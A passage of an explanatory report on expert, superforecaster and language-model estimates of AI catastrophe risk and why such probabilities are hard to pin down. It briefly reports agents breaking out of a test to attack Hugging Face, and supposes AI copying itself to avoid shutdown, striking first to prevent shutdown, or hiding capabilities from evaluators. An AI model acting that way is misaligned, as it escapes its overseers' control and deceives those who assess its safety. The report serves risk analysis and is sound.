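The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a high share thought it would be involved in almost every route to disaster, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

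Forecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, most often through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks. The 62% is compatible with the catastrophe forecasts because a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50.

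Faster progress also raised the forecasts for less deadly harms. The median expert expected the FBI to record $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

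Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

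Many researchers doubt that capability leads to danger so directly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call even electricity and the internet "normal", so the label allows for enormous effects, but they reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

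Part of their argument is that adoption is slow. According to Jotwell, they separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Invention can be fast, but diffusion takes much longer because organisations and professions change slowly. That gives people time to find mistakes before AI is running anything important.

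Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that control over how people use AI matters more than how intelligent it is. The Ezra Klein Show's 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, takes its title from this idea. A very capable system without access to money, machines or networks can do little. People can therefore limit the danger by restricting a system's permissions and monitoring what it does, even if they are unsure of its goals. More capable AI also helps defenders as well as attackers, since a company can use it to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals exploit them.

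They have kept this view while taking rapid progress more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, to become central to managing the risks.

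Critics reply that past technologies always left people in charge of the slow steps. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually be able to do everything a human can, including managing other AI systems. If it can, the bottlenecks that depend on human limits may disappear. Narayanan (2026) accepts part of this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

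Events in 2026 tested some of these claims, and the evidence on adoption is mixed. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are taking up AI in the most ordinary way imaginable, but revenue figures suggest unusually fast growth. Both could be true if most people use chatbots for everyday tasks while a few industries change quickly. AI is one such industry, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

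The July break-out is a problem for the argument from slow adoption, because the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was not a product. Slow adoption protects people from systems that are not yet in use, but an experimental system can do damage before anyone adopts it. The incident does support the emphasis on control, since a properly sealed test would have kept the agents in. It also supports the argument about defence, because Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack.

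Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to do much better on tasks with checkable answers than on long, messy ones, and so far they have been right about open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in their tests, and the results of METR's judgement tasks also support their view. Nothing in 2026 tested whether defence would keep up with an attempt to kill on a very large scale. Success in computer security may be a poor guide to defence against a biological attack, since engineers can repair software within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

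### Whether the risk would rise smoothly

Risk can jump even when capability rises smoothly. Suppose an attack has ten steps that all have to succeed, and an AI system has the same chance at each. If that chance is 50%, the whole attack works about 0.1% of the time. At 80% it works about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a sudden rise in the chance of completing the whole attack. In practice the change would be less abrupt, because real attackers can repeat a failed step and different attacks would become possible at different times.

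Some apparent jumps in capability appear because the public sees only some of the models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that capability took one step up with Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. The trend looks more like a general acceleration when the internal models are included.

The largest jump in capability would come from automated AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate would happen in months. This could happen if each improvement in AI made the next one arrive sooner. For example, if capability took one year to double and each later doubling took 20% less time than the last, any number of doublings would fit within five years (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5). Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but perhaps not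 before AI had become far more capable than people.

It is uncertain whether the feedback is that strong. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Research has already roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, so this bottleneck is not always severe, though it could become severe later.

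Whether the risk grows gradually or suddenly affects how much warning people would get. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity. That is more plausible if the risk rises gradually, because after a sudden jump the first serious disaster might also be the largest.

### Decades or years

Forecasts of when AI will match human professionals still span decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of forecasts from the institute's panel, collected in April and May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost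 of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Without that assumption, the forecasts would be later. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25).

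The same panel underestimated how soon AI would improve on METR's tasks. The institute asked how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the rise expected by December had happened within three weeks.

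But forecasters can overreact to a single result. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks. Forecasters' views have also changed direction. Among the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), almost all who revised their dates in 2025 moved them later, while everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

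The risk could start growing well before AGI arrives. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face mainly needed to be good at hacking.

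## What probabilities have experts and forecasters given?

Forecasts of the harm AI might do vary even more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Since 2022, researchers have asked AI scientists, skilled forecasters, a lecture audience and AI systems about the risk, and the median answers range from about 0.1% to 70%. Some of this spread arises because the questions differed, but two groups of people who answered the same question still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred after weeks of discussion with each other.

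The best-known estimates date from 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work. They are now out of date and mainly useful for showing how people disagree.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

A widely quoted estimate of the risk, 5%, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) later published in a journal. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 people replied. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

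The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers, and there is no simple rule for choosing between the two. Suppose three people answer 1%, 5% and 60%, and nobody knows which to believe. Trusting all three equally gives a probability of 22%, which is the mean. The median is 5%, and it would stay the same however high the third answer was. But a single high number, carelessly chosen, can raise the mean a lot.

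Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned other respondents to slightly different versions of the question. When they asked 661 people about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The same inconsistency appeared in the 2022 survey. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. A third group, of 655 people, considered only the next 100 years. Their median was still 5%, so either researchers put nearly all the risk in this century or they paid little attention to the date.

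Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, responds that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which makes it unlikely that activists inflated the figure. But only about one respondent in ten had thought about those impacts extensively, so the survey mostly records the impressions of people who know AI well but have not studied this question. Grace also acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to disempowerment.

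### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI and other threats. They worked in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the institute paid rewards for accuracy and good arguments.

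Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a global catastrophe, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. The experts' figures are rough because only about 30 AI experts answered. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' extinction median, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'.

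Both groups thought the risk was low at the time and would grow. The experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of catastrophe of about 0.04% up to 2030 and 0.24% over the following two decades. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a rise from about 0.001% to 0.04% over the same periods.

Different views about the arrival of AGI explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

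The teams' written arguments were more about whether AI could and would kill everyone. People who gave low forecasts said this would be extremely difficult, since millions live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Those who gave high forecasts replied that an AI system would have many methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains. They also argued that it might strike first to stop people from shutting it down, and that it would need to succeed only once.

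The experts were not typical of their professions. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Still, the experts' 3% is consistent with the 5% from the much broader survey of AI researchers, which also counted disempowerment.

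Few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Some participants instead blamed the format, recalling hastily written notes from teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. One had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements properly.

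### Two months of argument

The institute's next study, an adversarial collaboration between people concerned about AI and sceptics, did include video calls. In April and May 2023, 11 people from each side worked together to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

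The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

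The sceptics based their view partly on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The concerned group trusted theory more and started from a different precedent, the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. Neither starting point is reliable. Someone who always assumes slow change will miss any sudden break with the past. The comparison with mammals leaves out the fact that people design and train AI systems, while those mammals had no control over how humans developed.

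The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was a discovery by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow their 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points. The break-outs of 2026 come closer to the demonstrations the sceptics wanted than anything they could have seen in 2023, although people did stop the agents.

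### Do better forecasters worry less?

A better record of predicting events would be a reason to trust one side's view of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares their forecasts with the results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3%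 chance and experts 8.6%. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

The institute then found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. This matters more than any of the individual forecasts because a good short-range record is the most obvious basis for choosing between them, and is why people give superforecasters' estimates special weight. If the most accurate participants had clustered near 0.4%, or near 3%, that would have been a reason to prefer that number. Since accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar ranges of views, their records are little help in deciding whom to believe.

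The experts' better forecasts on AI are only a weak reason to side with them, because they covered just four questions and predicting a test score is a different skill from predicting whether AI will kill people. A more accurate view of AI progress probably would not have raised the superforecasters' risk estimates to the experts' level either, since the superforecasters' median for extinction was only 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070.

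The lack of a correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk is not conclusive, because the questions covered at most three years and many had nothing to do with AI. A correlation could still appear over longer periods. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

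### How the question changes the answer

Forecasters disagree partly because they are estimating different things. In the tournament, the same superforecasters thought a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity was more than five times as likely as extinction. An even lower threshold produces much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, set the threshold at harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of reaching it by 2030. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, and an event can meet the financial threshold with few or no deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people.

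Dates and conditions also make a large difference, and are easy to lose when people repeat a number. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two personal estimates of the risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The 70% is a conditional forecast, so quoting it as an overall probability would be a mistake.

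For people without training in probability, the answer format can matter even more. In an experiment that accompanied the tournament, the institute gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that a similar effect explains the researchers' 5%. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1%, and in the 2023 survey between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave 10% or more. That is a good reason to think the effect is smaller among researchers, but measuring it would require a similar experiment on them.

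Two studies from 2026 asked very different respondents the main question from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) surveyed 241 language models. The table compares their results with the other estimates.

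| Respondents | When | Event caused by AI | By | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts; superforecasters | June–October 2022 | More than 10% of humanity killed within five years | 2100 | Medians 12%; 2.13% | Hadshar |
| AI experts; superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | Medians 3%; 0.38% | Hadshar |
| 11 concerned people; 11 sceptics | April–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | Medians 20%; 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |
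| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk | March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies are largely unimpeded | No date | Median 40–60% before, 60–80% after | Kestin and Soares |
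| Experts on a recurring panel | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of humanity killed within five years | 2100 | Medians 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10% | Kauk |

Even before the talk began, the Harvard audience's median estimate was about ten times the researchers'. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would face little outside intervention, which made the question a conditional forecast. Respondents chose from seven ranges instead of giving their own number, and only one range was below 5%, so someone who put the risk at one in a million had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 4%.

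Because the answers were ranges, the median also exaggerates the talk's effect. It rose from the range centred on 50% to the next one, centred on 70%, but 61% of the audience didn't change their answer and the mean rose by only about six percentage points. Most of the change came from people fairly new to the subject. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The study is good evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates, but it can't show whether the new estimates are more accurate.

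People would still disagree even if they agreed on definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration also continued to disagree widely on the same question.

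### Why the agreement of language models is weak evidence

The language models Kauk surveyed gave answers that varied far less than those of researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models came from 33 developers, and most of the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause.

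The models' agreement on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question separately. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but language models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys of AI researchers, and developers use similar methods to shape how they answer. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. An error in that shared material would push many of the models in the same direction, and adding more models would not remove it.

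Under a standard formula, if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* judges is only as useful as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Nobody has measured *r* for these models, but if it were 0.5, the 241 models would be as useful as about two independent judges. The closeness of their answers doesn't show that they are accurate, because judges who all make the same mistake also agree. The formula applies to people too, including experts who read the same books and belong to the same movement.

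Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. This result is harder to explain as models repeating published opinion. More capable models might estimate the risk more accurately, but their developers might also have trained them differently. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, though their estimates varied less.

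Someone who asks several chatbots about the risk will therefore get similar numbers and may mistake them for a consensus among human experts. If people repeat those numbers online, developers may train later models on them, and chatbots could agree more closely without anyone learning more about the risk.

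## Why can no one state a precise probability?

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ so widely partly because people have nothing to check them against. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability. Each estimate reflects one person's judgement of how quickly AI will advance, how hard it will be to make safe and how well governments will respond.

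An unfamiliar quantity is easier to estimate when it has natural limits. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of Tanzania's population. Someone who has never looked it up can still be confident that it is between ten thousand and a billion. A probability, however, can be arbitrarily close to zero. In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

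### No agreed reference class

People usually estimate a risk by counting how often something similar has happened. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement. A car insurer can use all the drivers in a city, only those of a certain age, or only those with a certain type of car, and each choice gives a different answer. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who described this ambiguity in 1949 as the problem of the reference class.

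Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) suggests that in car insurance, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, the possible comparisons have little in common. The concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, but AI can also be compared to steam power, electricity and computers, none of which killed a tenth of humanity. Neither set of cases contains evidence about whether people will build AI far more capable than themselves, or lose control of it if they do.

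Forecasters often estimate the probability of events that have no exact precedent. Before 2015, for example, no country had left the eurozone, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit would still have belonged to several familiar groups of events, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning for politics, but argue that extinction caused by AI is much less like anything in the historical record.

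*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* treats a probability as only the prediction of some model. On this view, there is no single true probability to find, and the reference-class problem isn't really a problem. That may settle the philosophical question, but a government still has to decide which model to rely on.

People may not be able to list all the ways a catastrophe could happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025) draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. The risks of the most advanced AI may be even harder to quantify, because nobody has thought of some of the relevant events. The probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 100%, and nobody knows how much to set aside for outcomes missing from the list.

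*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why risk is harder to estimate for general-purpose AI than for nuclear power or aerospace. Engineers in those industries can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but AI developers can't do the same because people use general-purpose AI for almost anything, in settings its developers never see. Even a careful study of the routes to disaster may not produce a probability. Sienicki and Sienicki score such routes in detail but warn that the scores have no calibrated link to the chance of a catastrophe.

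### Why a quiet record proves little

The four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT appeared rule out only very large risks. If the annual risk was a constant *h*, the chance of four such years was (1 − *h*)^4, which falls to 5% when *h* is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record alone therefore can't exclude an annual risk of up to about 53%. Almost everyone believes the risk was lower, but they believe this because of what they know about AI systems, not because four years passed without a catastrophe.

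Excluding an annual risk of 1% at the same confidence level would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and excluding 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Adding a starting assumption doesn't solve the problem, because with so little data the result depends mostly on that assumption. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After four years without a catastrophe, it gives a one-in-six chance of one in the fifth. Someone who starts out confident that the risk is tiny will get a tiny estimate from the same four years.

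These calculations also assume that AI stays the same from year to year. The chatbots of 2022 could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. If only the last six months involved systems like today's, the record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above 99.7%. Companies will have replaced any one generation of AI several times before it has a long record.

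To measure how much AI helps attackers, researchers also need to know how often attacks succeed without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that information to become harder to get as criminals build AI into their ordinary work. Records of past incidents are already patchy. Common databases of software vulnerabilities, for instance, typically don't record whether AI played a part.

Researchers can sometimes use smaller events to estimate the risk of a large one that nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and can extrapolate from them how often very large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because asteroids follow well-understood physics and don't change their behaviour. Even so, astronomers can't use past impacts to predict whether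 people would manage to deflect the next big one.

The method does much worse with human behaviour. titotal tried it on a set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of attacks fell in a regular way as the death toll rose. Extending that trend to the death of all of humanity gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism over 50 years. But the death tolls in the data spanned a factor of about a thousand, and the calculation extended the trend by another factor of ten million. If the trend curved down slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. There are far fewer deaths from AI to extrapolate from, and they involve present-day systems, while most of the concern is about future ones.

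### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Outcomes for rare events come too slowly to show who is good at estimating their probability. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the lower forecast by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Starting from even odds, it would take about 330 such years to reach 20 to 1. A catastrophe in the first year would favour the higher forecast, but only by 10 to 1.

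Scoring people on many other questions doesn't solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. The second forecaster exaggerates some risks ten-thousandfold but scores almost as well, because a forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen scores nearly the same as a forecast of zero. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another. This is another reason to be careful with forecasters' records, which so far show little connection with their beliefs about AI risk.

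The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament relied partly on reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But forecasters can score well by agreeing with one another. Now that the tournament's medians are public, participants in a future tournament could score well by staying close to them, and a narrower range of answers would not mean that anyone had learned more.

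Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters are biased towards high estimates. Under one popular scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to guess high. But the penalty applies only if the event occurs. If the true annual risk were 1%, a forecaster who put it at one in a million would have a 74% chance of looking right for the next 30 years. If the event were human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

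### What survivors cannot see

People can only study histories that left someone alive to study them. This observer selection effect weakens any argument that a risk is low because people have survived so far. If a thousand planets each faced a 90% chance of losing all their inhabitants, about 100 would survive, and their inhabitants would all look back on a perfect safety record, just as they would if there had never been any danger.

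Physicists once overlooked this in a real safety assessment. Before a particle collider started running at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists argued, in part, that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this reasoning was flawed, because observers would find the Earth intact whether such disasters were common or not. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect, using a model of when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. By then, the collider had been running for five years based on the flawed report.

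Observer selection matters most for extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to record it, so the absence of such disasters from the record is evidence that the risk is low, although weak evidence for a technology only a few years old. Observer selection also casts some doubt on Ord's inference that natural risks must be small because humanity has survived 2,000 centuries. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying events that would have left traces without killing everyone, such as smaller impacts and eruptions.

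Some researchers have tried to reverse this reasoning to derive a probability. The doomsday argument assumes that a person alive today is a typical member of all the people who will ever live. If humanity had a vast future, today's people would be among the very first, which would be a strange coincidence, so the future is probably shorter. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to conclude that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%.

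The reference-class problem returns here, because the calculation requires deciding who or what counts as an observer: every human, every intelligent being, or every moment of someone's experience. *Apocalypse Now?* argues that having several possible classes does no harm as long as people choose among them without bias. Whether or not that is right, the figure has little use in the debate about AI, because it combines every cause of catastrophe and isn't based on any information about how AI works.

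### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose someone did produce a careful calculation showing that the risk from an AI system was one in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure is really the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound, and write P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. Then:

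P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does, the total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the original figure of one in a million, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. Experts also make mistakes about the underlying science. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4–8 megatons, but it yielded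 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. One analysis of the Brookhaven collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the analysis's upper limit on the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme case, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, though nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

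This correction matters mainly for extreme estimates. It raises an estimate of one in a million to one in ten thousand, but hardly changes an estimate of 5%. It also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe but has a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%, the overall risk is about 71%.

Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave several reasons why microscopic black holes would not destroy the Earth, each of which would hold even if the one before it failed. Anthropic's case for the safety of its models also has several layers, but they are less independent, because if a model were hiding strong capabilities, the company might misjudge both what the model could do and whether its safeguards would stop it.

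The formula can't give a precise answer, though, because nobody knows how to estimate the risk if the argument fails. The example used 1%, which is little more than a guess. If that risk were 0.01%, the total would be about two in a million, and if it were 10%, the total would be about one in a thousand, or 500 times higher.

Uncertainty also doesn't justify a high estimate. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, trying to be humble, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The man wrongly assumed that an event he knew little about must be fairly likely. Adding a few percent to the probability of every unfamiliar danger would repeat his mistake. An estimate of the risk from a flawed argument therefore needs its own reasons, such as a plausible way for the harm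 to happen.

### Why safety tests do not close the gap

Companies test their models extensively before release, but most tests measure only what a model can do. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. The risk also depends on who will use a model, what they will attack and how good the defences are, none of which a test score measures.

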